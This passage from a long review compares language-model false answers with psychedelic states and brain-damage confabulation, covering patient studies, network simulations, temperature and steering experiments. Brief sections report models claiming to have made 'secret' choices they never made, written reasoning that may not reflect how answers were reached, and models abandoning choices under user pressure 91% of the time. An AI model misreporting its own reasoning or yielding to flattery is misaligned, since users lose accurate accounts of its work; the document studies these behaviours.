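Another weakness of most human scans is that they measure blood flow rather than the firing of neurons. *Psilocybin Prolongs the Neurovascular Coupling Response in Mouse Visual Cortex* describes recordings of neurons and nearby blood vessels while mice looked at moving stripes. The drug prolonged the response of the blood vessels, so a difference between psilocybin and placebo in a scan could partly reflect the drug's effect on blood vessels.

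The entropy of brain activity is the measure closest to the theory. Zeifman and colleagues found that volunteers with more varied activity an hour after 25 mg of psilocybin lost more confidence in their negative self-beliefs, with a correlation of 0.84 in ten people. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.96. Some of the variety may also be more structured than the word "entropy" suggests. *Beneath psilocybin's apparent brain chaos, scientists find signs of a hidden order* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in Nature in which activity on psilocybin became organised around what people were doing, especially in those who felt a sense of unity.

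A recording of a resting brain can't show how much weight a prior gets, because nobody knows what the person was expecting. The experimenter has to control the expectation and the evidence, and measure choice and confidence as well as neural activity. The Berlin recordings come closest, since the researchers could check whether cells that encoded the rats' expectation became active before a false alarm. Delgado-Sallent and colleagues also recorded from the frontal cortex while their mice performed a task. On psilocybin, the cells whose activity normally peaks at the moment of choice peaked later and lower. This matches the mice's longer wait, but the result would look the same whether a habit had weakened or a threshold had risen.

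## Patients who confabulate after brain damage

Some people with brain damage confabulate, which means they give fluent, specific and false answers without knowing that they are false. A chatbot that invents a reference resembles these patients more than it resembles someone on LSD who sees a wall breathe. Clinical confabulation is therefore the main alternative to psychedelics as a comparison for language models.

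### Two patients

Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a 61-year-old man who drank a bottle of whisky a day and collapsed in the street. C had Korsakoff syndrome, a severe loss of memory caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). It was the early 2000s, but C said it was 1976 and he was 42. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there for two days. He believed his brother had emigrated, although the brother visited every week. He said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, but he had actually held that job 30 years earlier. His general intelligence had declined only a little.

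The second patient, a retired psychiatrist, was in hospital after an aneurysm burst in an artery at the front of the brain. According to Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, she believed she was working at the clinic and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients.

Neurologists distinguish "provoked" confabulations, which are false answers to questions, from "behaviourally spontaneous" ones, which the patient acts on. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) describes 29 people with amnesia, 10 of whom acted on their false beliefs. One prepared for dinner guests who were not coming. Another thought he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who regularly visited him. A patient can show one form with little or none of the other. One who acted on false beliefs gave only one false answer on a questionnaire, while another gave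 seven and acted on none. A chatbot's invented reference is closer to the provoked form, since it comes in reply to a question.

### Memories that do not belong to the present

Schnider proposes that healthy brains constantly call up memories and ideas that have nothing to do with the present, and that the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets, marks them as irrelevant. It does this within about 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the person recognises what the memory is. When damage disables this filter, patients feel that an old habit is something they have to do now.

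The main test uses a long series of pictures, some of which appear more than once. Patients indicate the repeats. About an hour later they see the same pictures in a different order, and have to indicate only the repeats within the new series. Every picture now looks familiar, so familiarity no longer helps. The score is

$$\text{confusion} = \frac{\text{false alarms}_2}{\text{hits}_2} - \frac{\text{false alarms}_1}{\text{hits}_1}$$

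A patient who finds 36 repeats in each series, with 2 false alarms in the first and 20 in the second, scores 0.5. In Nahum and colleagues' study, patients who acted on their confabulations averaged 0.52 and the others averaged 0.18.

In another test, patients predicted which of two faces would have a black disk on its nose. Occasionally the disk didn't appear, which meant it had moved to the other face. Patients who acted on their confabulations stayed with the old face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. The psychiatrist similarly kept expecting patients who never came.

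In predictive coding terms, these people learn too little from prediction errors. Suppose someone is 90% sure that patients are waiting, and each empty waiting room halves that expectation. After three empty rooms it has fallen to 11%. If each room lowers it by only a twentieth, it is still 77%. Such slow updating is the opposite of a relaxed prior, although the test can't show whether the old expectation is too precise or the error signal too weak.

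Good evidence supports the theory for confabulations that patients act on, and Schnider does not claim that it covers other kinds. Even for those that patients act on, the theory is incomplete, because only a minority of people with the typical damage confuse reality for long, and nearly all of them eventually recover. In Nahum and colleagues' study, the best predictor of false answers on the questionnaire was slowness on a test of mental flexibility, which accounted for 70% of the variation between patients.

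### Source and checking

An older theory attributes confabulation to poor *source monitoring*, the ability to tell where a memory came from. Someone with this problem might mistake a story they had heard or a plan they had only imagined for an event in their own life. Schnider reports that confabulating patients do sometimes recall something as having happened when they have only talked about it.

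The direct evidence for the theory is poor. In a 1997 study, a confabulating patient did no worse on tests of source memory than patients who did not confabulate. Schnider, who favours a rival theory, obtained similar results, which are unpublished. These tests require slow, deliberate thought, so they could miss a fault in a quicker process. A related theory, that patients fail to check the content of what they remember, has better support. Confabulating patients made more mistakes when retelling fairy tales and Bible stories, which are not memories of their own lives.

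The philosopher Hirstein proposes in *What is confabulation?* that confabulation occurs in two stages. First, a damaged memory or perceptual system supplies a false answer. Then the brain's frontal systems fail to reject it. This explains why many people with damage to the hippocampus, which is needed to form memories, admit that they cannot remember. The account also covers Anton's syndrome, in which people who are at least partly blind insist that they can see.

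The theory predicts that the rate of false statements is the rate of false candidates multiplied by the share that the check misses.

| Damage | False candidates | Share the check misses | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Memory only | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Check only | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Both | 60% | 80% | 48% |

Metapsychology's *Brain Fiction*, a review of Hirstein's theory, objects that the theory may have one stage too many. Many confabulations are plausible enough that a listener would believe them without knowing that the patient had been in hospital for months, so the process that produces candidates may be working normally. If healthy memory offered a false candidate 40% of the time, losing the check alone would produce false statements 32% of the time. Another difficulty is that standard tests of planning and control do not separate patients who act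 on confabulations from others with equally severe amnesia. Hirstein could reply that the relevant check is more specialised than the abilities those tests measure.

The two-stage theory is the easiest to apply to a language model. The model's stored knowledge supplies a candidate answer, and something should stop that answer if it has no support. Researchers have looked for a circuit that does this. But Hirstein's definition of confabulation also requires that the person believes the claim, is confident of it, and *should* know that it is badly grounded, meaning that a properly working brain would have rejected it. A language model may never have learned the check that a patient has lost.

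### Do patients fill gaps?

Edwards argues for the word "confabulation" on the assumption that patients fill gaps in memory. Clinicians once assumed this too, and thought patients did it to avoid embarrassment, but the evidence for this is weak.

Nahum and colleagues asked 25 of their patients about things that do not exist, with questions such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a watercove?". Twenty patients invented nothing. On average, patients made up 0.6 answers out of 15, or 4%. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites similar results for questions that almost nobody could answer, such as what the patient did on 13 March 1985. There are exceptions, such as C, who said that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. The patients who invented more answers about non-existent things also gave more false answers about themselves.

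*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) runs a much larger version of this test on language models. It uses more than 60,000 plausible names for things that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and counts any answer that does not decline as an error. Six fairly small models described the invented thing 33% of the time when asked what it meant, and wrongly treated it as real 16% of the time when asked whether it existed. For one set of invented terms, the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash had error rates of 42% and 6% on the same two questions.

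The questions put to the patients also assumed that the thing existed, so the fairest comparison is between their 4% and the models' 33% or 42%. The comparison is rough, because Jung and Gonen's names imitate real technical terms and might fool more people than "Princess Lolita" does. Still, the models appear to fill gaps more readily than the patients do, even though the patients' condition is supposed to explain the models' behaviour.

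### Inventing reasons without a damaged memory

People can also confabulate when the part of the brain that speaks is healthy but lacks information. Surgeons have treated some people's epilepsy by cutting the connection between the two halves of the brain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts an experiment, described by Gazzaniga and LeDoux in 1978, in which the speaking left half of one such patient's brain saw a chicken claw and the right half saw a snow scene. The patient's right hand picked a picture of a chicken and the left hand picked a shovel. The left half had no information about the snow scene, but it invented a reason for choosing the shovel.

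*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats confabulation after brain damage as evidence that people, too, work by completing patterns. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares the patient's explanation with the reasoning that language models write out before an answer, which may not reflect how the models reached that answer. The paper describes this analogy as speculative.

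*Choice blindness* experiments appear to show something similar in people with no brain damage. In the original version, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then used a card trick to hand them the other one. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to point out 87% of the swaps at the time, and that some justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had. Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with pairs of chatbot replies in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people failed to report 91% of 200 swaps.

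Participants who don't report a swap may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) told participants about the swaps afterwards and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. They correctly identified 65.5% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at swaps, including unreported ones. Of ten people who had reported nothing in one of the experiments, eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen, and most had assumed that the swaps were part of the experiment.

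The 65.5% combines 83% for colour photographs with 29% for black-and-white faces. The original experiment also used faces, so some people may really have missed the swaps. But people in these experiments probably invent many of their reasons to go along with the experimenter, which is not confabulation in the clinical sense.

Wu also tested 15 language models, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the reply it had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When the transcript included the model's choice but not its reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that some models detect the switch by matching text, not by monitoring themselves. That is probably right, but checking the text is a sensible method, just as it is sensible for a person to check an earlier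 decision against written notes.

### How confabulation differs from a psychedelic state

| | Psychedelic state | Clinical confabulation | Unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness that something is wrong | Usually kept, since people know they took a drug | Usually absent | Depends on the question; a model may deny that a thing exists but describe it if the user assumes it does |
| Form of the false content | Mostly perceived | Mostly asserted, sometimes acted on | Asserted |
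| Certainty | Mixed; insights can feel certain | High | Often expressed, but felt confidence has no known equivalent |

A chatbot's error is much closer in form to a confabulating patient's than to that of someone on a psychedelic. The chatbot and the patient both make false statements, whereas someone on psilocybin may see a wall breathe and correctly say that it isn't moving. The difference is smaller for false insights, because a person who leaves a psychedelic session convinced of a new, false belief also asserts it.

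The comparison fails when a patient or a model is challenged. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes confabulators as having a strong feeling of being right and resisting correction, whereas language models often give way. After a model had chosen between two replies, Wu's simulated user said that the other one was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median model abandoned its choice 91.4% of the time. A reasonable person might also yield on such judgments of quality, but a patient who is sure he is at work doesn't give up that belief so easily.

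### Language models measured against patients

*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) makes the boldest published claim, that the parallel between Korsakoff confabulation and language-model errors is formal and "not metaphorical". It argues that patients and models both produce output in one direction without reviewing it, so only an outsider can catch the mistakes. It traces the patients' problem to hippocampal damage, but Schnider reports that confabulating patients often have no such damage. It also treats the model's fluency as the counterpart of the patient's conviction, although a fluent sentence need not express confidence.

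*Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia* (Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of a different disorder, aphasia, which is a loss of language after brain damage. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently and grammatically, but often make little sense and have trouble understanding others. The researchers analysed brain scans of people at rest, treating the changing activity as a ball that rolls between valleys in a landscape. They measured how long the ball stayed in each valley and how often it moved between them, and summarised how uneven these numbers were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the values are equal and approaches 1 when a few dominate.

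They did the same for the internal activity of four language models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.1, after giving them random inputs. The models' scores were closest to those of people with Wernicke's aphasia. But only six people in the study had that condition, so finding no significant difference between them and GPT-2 is weak evidence of similarity. More importantly, the researchers did not score any answers as true or false. They acknowledge that the causes may differ, and that people with this aphasia speak less coherently than language models write.

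The models' landscapes also had deeper valleys than those of human brains, whereas the landscape of a brain on psychedelics is supposed to be flatter. But a landscape of network activity is not a landscape of beliefs, so this difference does not show that language models are the reverse of a brain on psychedelics.

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) disrupted layers of a 13-billion-parameter language model that can process images, then gave it the same picture-naming and sentence-completion tests as stroke patients. A statistical model trained on the patients' errors predicted what brain damage would go with the language model's errors. In about two-thirds of the test conditions, the predicted damage matched that of patients with similar errors better than chance.

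This shows that a damaged model can make some of the same kinds of word errors as people with brain damage. The researchers state that the result does not imply a shared mechanism. It also reveals little about unsupported answers, which come from undamaged models and usually contain no such errors.

### A patient has a past

Much of what C said had once been true. He had been an aircraft technician, and his confabulations were partly real memories that he placed at the wrong time. A language model has no personal past to misremember, which is why Pantsar and Fabry objected to the word "confabulation" in its narrow sense.

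*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to choose secretly from ten numbered options. No choice existed yet, because every run had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state. Once a model had named an option, it stuck to it about 99% of the time and explained why it had chosen it. The model made the decision only when it named the option, though a user would think it was reporting an earlier one. When the researchers instead wrote a secret choice into the context, the models recovered it in all 160 cases, so they can retain a choice that exists.

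Hirstein best answers the objection by pointing out that even in Korsakoff syndrome, many confabulations are made up on the spot and correspond to no memory. Other confabulations do not concern the past. A split-brain patient who holds a key in the left hand, out of sight, may confidently call it a pen or a lighter, because the half of the brain that controls speech produces an answer without having the information.

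This reply preserves the broad comparison but limits what Schnider's filter can explain. The filter sorts real memories by whether they apply now, so the closest equivalent of its failure in a language model would be stating an outdated fact, such as naming a president who has left office. C made the same error when he named Carter as the American president. A filter for outdated memories would not catch an invented book title, because the title was never real. For errors of that kind, the useful part of the clinical comparison is the failure to withhold an answer, which can be explained without a relaxed prior or confusion about the past.

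## Artificial networks altered to imitate psychedelic effects

Researchers can change one part of an artificial network, leave the rest alone and then inspect every unit, which no drug or brain injury allows. Several groups have imitated psychedelic effects this way in image-processing networks and language models. A simulation can show whether a proposed change is enough to produce an effect, but it can't establish what happens in a brain.

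### Networks that dream while awake

The most detailed simulation comes from Bredenberg, Normandin and colleagues (2026). In *Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics*, they propose that the drugs put the waking brain partway into a dreaming state. They call this the oneirogen hypothesis, after the word for a substance that brings on dreams. One set of connections in their network, the recognition pathway, carries information up from an image to more abstract layers. The other, the generative pathway, runs down and can produce an image from activity in the top layer.

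The network learned by the wake-sleep algorithm, a method from 1995 that alternates between two phases:

1. In the wake phase, a real image enters at the bottom and the recognition pathway drives the network. The generative pathway learns to reproduce the resulting activity.
2. In the sleep phase, random activity starts at the top and the generative pathway drives the network, which produces an image of its own. The recognition pathway learns to recover the activity that produced the image.

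After training, the researchers mixed the phases. In simplified form, the activity of a unit is

$$r = f(h, \mu, \alpha) + \text{noise}$$

where $h$ is the signal from below, $\mu$ is the signal from above and $f$ is a rule for combining them. When $\alpha$ is 0 the rule returns $h$, as in waking, and when $\alpha$ is 1 it returns $\mu$, as in sleep. The simulated drug raises $\alpha$ while the network looks at an image. If the rule were a plain average, a unit that received 0 from the image and 10 from above would have an activity of 3 at an $\alpha$ of 0.3, so it would signal something that was not in the picture.

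The biological argument, like the relaxed-priors account, starts from pyramidal cells. These neurons receive signals from higher areas on their outer branches, the apical dendrites, and signals from the senses on branches near the cell body. Serotonin 2A receptors sit on the outer branches, so Bredenberg and colleagues infer that psychedelics give signals from higher areas more influence, whereas Carhart-Harris and Friston infer that the drugs give them less.

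In a network trained on handwritten digits, raising $\alpha$ added pen strokes that were not in the original. At the highest settings, the image was unrelated to the digit shown but still looked roughly like a digit. The same happened with a black input image, which represented closed eyes. The false strokes appeared on top of the real digit without dimming it, partly because the researchers chose a mixing rule that favours whichever signal is stronger.

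A network trained on small photographs produced ripples, which Bredenberg and colleagues compare to the breathing and rippling that people report at low doses. The ripples may only reflect the network's failure to learn to generate realistic photographs, which weakens the comparison. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with larger networks trained by another method, raising $\alpha$ only in the upper layers. One trained on photographs produced textures and geometric shapes, and one trained on faces produced increasingly bizarre features. In the photograph network, a small increase in $\alpha$ changed only fine detail, while larger increases also changed the overall image.

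As controls, the researchers added random noise to the trained network's units without raising $\alpha$, and separately raised $\alpha$ in an untrained network. Both produced something like television static. In this simulation, organised hallucinations required learned top-down signals. This result bears on the relaxed-priors account, which has trouble explaining why noise should make a wall seem to breathe, swelling slowly instead of flickering.

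Other results are weaker evidence about the cause. The activity of single units in response to a fixed image became more variable as $\alpha$ rose, because the generative pathway kept supplying new samples of what an image might be. Plain noise had the same effect. Carhart-Harris and Friston cite more varied brain activity in support of weaker priors, but stronger top-down signals or noisier neurons would also produce it. The simulated drug also caused larger changes in the network's connections, most of all at an $\alpha$ of about 0.5, and noise did this too. Bredenberg and colleagues warn against calling these changes learning, since they need not improve anything.

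The simulation produces false content but not confidence in it. The researchers trained a separate program to identify the digit from the network's waking activity. As $\alpha$ rose, the program's accuracy fell and its outputs varied more. Nothing in the network settled on a wrong digit, so the simulation does not explain false insights or why a chatbot sounds sure of an invented reference.

### Added expectations, not weakened ones

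In the example of the listener in the dark room, $\alpha$ corresponds to the prior's share of the total precision. That share is 0.8 when the prior has a precision of 4 and the ears have a precision of 1, and it falls to 0.5 when the prior relaxes. In the relaxed-priors account, psychedelics therefore lower the quantity that the simulated drug raises. The match is not exact, because the top layer starts from random activity in the dream phase, so it holds no settled expectation about the present scene. But the lower layers receive the network's knowledge of what images are usually like, and adding more of it produces the hallucinations.

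Bredenberg and colleagues compare their model's predictions with those of other theories, including the relaxed-priors account (REBUS) and DeepDream.

| Predicted effect of a psychedelic | Dream-state model | REBUS | DeepDream |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron's responses to the same stimulus vary more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pairs of neurons stay as correlated across stimuli as before | Yes | No | No |
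| Silencing the apical dendrites reduces variation more than it does without the drug | Yes | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Silencing higher areas affects lower areas more than it does without the drug | Yes | No | Yes |
| The drug acts through the circuits that replay experience during sleep | Yes | No | No |

The researchers did not simulate the relaxed-priors account, so that column gives their reading of the theory, and the theory's supporters might fill it in differently. A study in which psilocybin barely changed connectivity in people doing a task gives some support to the second row. The fourth row would be the most useful to test, because the two theories predict effects in opposite directions. Nobody seems to have run that experiment in animals given a psychedelic. Bredenberg and colleagues also caution that "higher" and "lower" areas are hard to separate in a brain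 whose regions all connect to one another.

The editors of eLife, which published the study, called the evidence convincing that stronger top-down connections can reproduce some features of hallucinations. They added that it is not clear that the model applies to drugs acting on the serotonin 2A receptor in particular. That is fair, because anything that mixed dreaming into waking would produce the same pictures. The Berlin experiment in which rats heard tones that were not played is better evidence that psilocybin itself strengthens expectations.

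DeepDream, the last column in the table, is an older program that Google engineers released in 2015. It starts with a network trained to recognise objects, finds what a chosen layer has faintly detected in a picture, and alters the picture to strengthen that detection. After many repetitions, a cloud that slightly resembled a dog looks clearly like one. In 2017, Suzuki and colleagues applied the method to panoramic video and showed it to people in a virtual-reality headset, who reported visual experiences that resembled those on psilocybin in some respects. DeepDream has no separate generative pathway and doesn't imitate any known action of a drug, but it amplifies what the network has learned to detect, so it too is closer to a strengthened prior than to a relaxed one.

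### Turning attention away from language

*The age of spiritual machines* (Skipper, Kuc and colleagues, 2024) simulates a different idea, that psychedelics disrupt the use of language to sort experience into categories. Someone who loses labels such as "me" might feel at one with everything. The researchers cite a stroke patient who lost her language and later described her self dissolving into the universe.

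They used CLIP and FLAVA, two networks that represent texts and images as points in a shared space, so that a caption lies close to its picture. The experiment had four steps:

1. The small language model GPT-2 continued statements from questionnaires about altered states, such as unity or anxiety, for 75 tokens each at a temperature of 2.
2. An unaltered copy of CLIP or FLAVA computed a point for each statement.
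3. Altered copies computed a point for each continuation, together with a black image. The researchers tried 2,013 combinations of weights for text and images, from strong suppression to strong amplification.
4. The researchers measured how similar the two points were by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppressing both text and images lowered the similarity for every kind of experience, but less for unity, disembodiment and the loss of self than for anxiety. Skipper and colleagues interpret the smaller drop as the networks becoming more aligned with those three states. Suppression also blurred the boundaries between categories, so that "giraffe" moved closer to "banana".

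If linguistic categories count as high-level priors, blurring them is a kind of relaxation, which makes this simulation closer to Carhart-Harris and Friston's theory than the dream-state model is. But an unaltered GPT-2 wrote all the texts, so the altered networks did not describe anything. A smaller loss of similarity could also occur because statements about emptiness and oneness are vague and may have fewer distinctions to lose than statements about fear. Skipper and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circularity, because the texts were generated from the same statements they were compared with, and suggest that the altered models should generate the text in future versions. The study has no questions with right or wrong answers, so it can't show whether a network with blurred categories would make more false statements.

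### Raising the temperature

Raising a language model's temperature makes its choice of words more random. Mahon's essay likens this change to a psychedelic, and its effect on factual accuracy is easy to measure. But a language model has no equivalent of $\alpha$, and raising the temperature does not isolate the effect of a weakened prior.

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) report the largest effects in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. For each of five models, they took from each of three quizzes 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at a temperature of zero, without any document to consult. Then they raised the temperature in steps to 2 and asked every question ten times at each step. Accuracy fell steadily in all five models. Some small models lost more than 60% of their accuracy, while GPT-4o-mini and the larger of two Qwen models lost less.

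The design guarantees some fall in accuracy, because the correct answer was always the most likely one at the start, and a higher temperature lowers the probability of the most likely answer. When the correct answer is the second most likely, a higher temperature can make the model more accurate, since the model never chooses that answer at a temperature of zero. Fastowski and colleagues left such questions out because they wanted to know how firmly a model holds the facts it has. They also counted every answer without the right word as wrong, so the fall includes both plausible falsehoods and any gibberish that small models produce at high temperatures.

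Within the range that operators normally use, temperature matters much less. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares temperatures of 0 and 1 in four recent open models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. Qwen3.6-35B, for example, gave a complete answer 15.8% of the time at 0 and 16.0% at 1. Random sampling evidently did not cause its failures, since they persisted without it. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar stability when models answer from a text in the prompt. Most models' scores changed by no more than 0.02 between temperatures of 0 and 1, but the older Falcon-7B dropped from 0.60 to 0.47 on one set of questions.

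In the biggest test, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated documents from a made-up database and asked 35 models about them. To measure invention directly, Roig included questions about people and things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer to these had to be invented. Roig tried four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1) in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of combinations, but one of the higher temperatures gave the fewest inventions in 53%.

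The count does not support Roig's conclusion that higher temperatures reduce invention for most models. If temperature made no difference, one of the three higher settings, out of four, would be best in about 75% of combinations. One of them was best in only 53%, so zero did better than chance here too. The differences were also small. With shorter documents, the typical gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 points, while the gap between the best and worst models was more than 70. Even at each model's best temperature, rates of invention ranged from 1.2% to 78% across models.

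Randomness did help some models avoid repeating themselves endlessly when the documents were long. They got stuck in these loops up to 48 times as often at a temperature of zero as at 1. Psychedelics are said to have a similar benefit in the annealing comparison, where a little disorder makes it possible to leave a rut. But the models only had to escape a loop of words, which did not require them to revise anything they had stored.

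Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more repeatable, but *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out that this cannot supply a fact the model never learned or correct one it learned wrongly. A temperature of zero removes few unsupported answers, so loosened word choice is unlikely to be their main cause.

### Switching off creative components

Temperature acts only on the final choice of words. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) altered components inside two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each component was either an attention head or a quarter of one of the other main processing blocks. They switched a component off by replacing its output with its average output, which removes whatever it contributes to a particular text.

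Glazer and colleagues first had the models write short stories with each component switched off in turn, and ranked the components by how much less creative the stories became. They called the top ten in each model the creative components. They then switched these off one at a time while the model answered 2,000 factual questions from each of two quizzes, and did the same with 200 components chosen at random. Switching off several of the creative components raised accuracy on both quizzes by much more than switching off random ones did. They report gains only for the creative components that beat the random ones, so the finding holds for only some of the ten.

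Some of the corrections fixed factual errors. Llama originally answered "Greedo" when asked for the slug-like gangster in Star Wars, but answered "Jabba the Hutt" with one attention head switched off. Other corrections changed only the wording. Qwen's answer went from "clothing" to "skirt" on a question about what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of. The quizzes accept only exact matches, so part of the improvement may come from more precise phrasing.

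The researchers also steered each model with a "creativity direction", the average difference in its internal activity between writing unconventional stories using three given words and writing plain stories using the same words. Adding this direction while the models worked made factual answers worse and stories more surprising, as measured by how far the meaning shifts from one sentence to the next. Subtracting it had the opposite effects.

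| Steering | Llama, correct answers | Llama, surprise | Qwen, correct answers | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from creativity | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| None | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| Towards creativity | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

A second direction, which separated each model's wrong answers from its right ones, pointed much the same way as the creativity direction, with a cosine of 0.69 in Llama and 0.74 in Qwen. The control weakens this evidence a little, because the direction for sentiment in film reviews, which should have been unrelated to creativity, had a cosine of −0.46 with the creativity direction in Qwen.

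The experiment with switched-off components makes it unlikely that creative components cause false answers by loosening all of a model's expectations equally. The software always picked the highest-ranked word, and with no document in the prompt, weakening all of the model's stored knowledge equally would not change which word ranked highest. The components must therefore have changed the order of the answers.

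Uneven loosening could do that. When asked where the 2006 football World Cup took place, Qwen gave the winner, Italy, instead of the host, Germany. Suppose a general association with the tournament favours Italy by 3 to 1, and specific knowledge about the host favours Germany by 4 to 1. Germany then leads by 4 to 3. Halving the exponent on the specific knowledge turns its 4 into a 2, and Italy leads by 3 to 2. If a creative component weakened specific knowledge in this way, switching that component off would restore the right answer. The results are compatible with this explanation but don't favour it over others.

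A likelier explanation is that the models have learned to invent details. Their training text includes a great deal of fiction, where a made-up detail is often the right way to continue. Components that support storytelling may stay partly active during a quiz. This explanation fits the way Glazer and colleagues obtained their creativity direction, because their prompts for unconventional stories ruled out the obvious plot. A story using the words "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", for example, could not be about filling up at a petrol station. A model pushed to avoid the obvious will do badly in a quiz, where the obvious answer is usually correct, even if its knowledge is intact.

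Repeated sampling could help to distinguish loosened knowledge from a storytelling mode. A model with loosened knowledge should vary its wrong answers and defer more readily to a document, while a model in a storytelling mode might give the same wrong answer every time. Glazer and colleagues did not test this. They also told the models to reply with a single word or phrase and did not count refusals, so their gains are in choosing the right answer, not in withholding an unsupported one.

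Creativity and false answers also don't always rise and fall together. *Shakespearean Sparks* found that both rose with temperature, but *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) reports that some methods for reducing false answers increase divergent creativity, the production of varied and unusual ideas, while others reduce it. If a single looseness controlled both, every method that reduced false answers should also have reduced the variety of ideas.

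### Telling a chatbot that it is on a drug

*LLMs on Drugs* put 100 multiple-choice science questions to GPT-5-mini under each of five conditions. In four of them, a single sentence told the model that it was on LSD, cocaine, alcohol or cannabis, and the fifth condition was sober. The model had to end its reply with the letter of its answer. Replies without a letter counted as wrong, except in the last column below, which leaves them out.

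| Condition | Correct out of 100 | Replies without a letter | Correct among replies with a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 45 | 21 | 57% |
| Cannabis | 30 | 38 | 48% |
| Cocaine | 21 | 55 | 47% |
| LSD | 19 | 53 | 40% |
| Alcohol | 10 | 60 | 25% |

Under the LSD prompt, the score fell by more than half, mostly because of replies that contained no answer letter. The paper notes that the model often began to reason correctly but never reached an answer. Among the replies that did contain a letter, only the drop for alcohol is too large to attribute to chance, given so few questions. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the questions answered under one prompt may have been easier than those answered under another.

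The low sober score may also reflect a technical problem. GPT-5-mini generates hidden reasoning before it replies, and OpenAI counts those tokens towards the reply limit, which was 300 tokens in this experiment. A prompt that made the model ramble could exhaust that limit before any letter appeared. The paper describes the LSD and cocaine replies as confident confabulation, but the experiment did not measure confidence, and the cocaine prompt told the model to respond in a hyper-confident manner.

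*Can LLMs Get High?* (2026) tests imitation more directly. Five models, including ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, wrote 3,000 narratives, some from neutral prompts and others from prompts to write as if they had taken psilocybin, LSD, DMT, ayahuasca or mescaline. The researchers compared these with 1,085 reports from Erowid, a website where people describe their drug experiences. Average similarity to the human reports rose from 0.156 with neutral prompts to 0.548 with drug prompts. Scores on a questionnaire about mystical experience rose from 0.046 to 0.748.

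A large rise in similarity was almost inevitable, since a story about taking LSD will resemble other such stories more than a neutral text does. The mystical intensity of the narratives is more informative. It was uniformly high for all five drugs, although the narratives differed in style. The researchers interpret the narratives as mimicry without experience. The uniform intensity fits this interpretation, because a writer who works from the popular idea of a trip will include a revelation in nearly every story.

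A drug prompt can be very strong evidence about what sort of text comes next. Suppose the odds of a mystical trip story are 1 to 99 before the prompt, and the prompt is 900 times as likely to precede such a story as to precede anything else. The odds then become about 9 to 1, without any change in $\lambda$, the weight of the model's stored knowledge.

LSD can cause visions in a person who has never read about them, and it acts whether or not the person knows they have taken it. A chatbot's imitation of a drug's effects, however, depends entirely on the words in the prompt. If a user tells it that it has taken an invented drug that makes people speak only in questions, it will probably do so.

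## Experiments that set stored knowledge against the prompt

To measure how heavily a model relies on stored knowledge when it meets new evidence, researchers give it a document that contradicts something it learned in training, then ask about the disputed fact. Raising the model's temperature or telling it that it has taken LSD does not measure this. The last of the four predictions about relaxed priors was that the answers of a model with a weakened prior should agree with the document more often.

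As with the listener, the method measures only the relative weight of stored knowledge and the prompt. A model that switches from "Paris" to "London" when its prompt names London as the capital of France may have given its stored knowledge too little weight or the prompt too much.

### A false sentence and 450 questions

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (May 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, using 9,970 calls. Most questions were about creative works, such as who directed a film. Their subjects ranged from obscure to famous, with between 27 and almost half a million Wikipedia page views a month. In the simplest condition, one confident sentence containing a wrong answer came before the question. The wrong answers were picked at random from answers to the same type of question, so a few were absurd, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the American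 politician Rand Paul.

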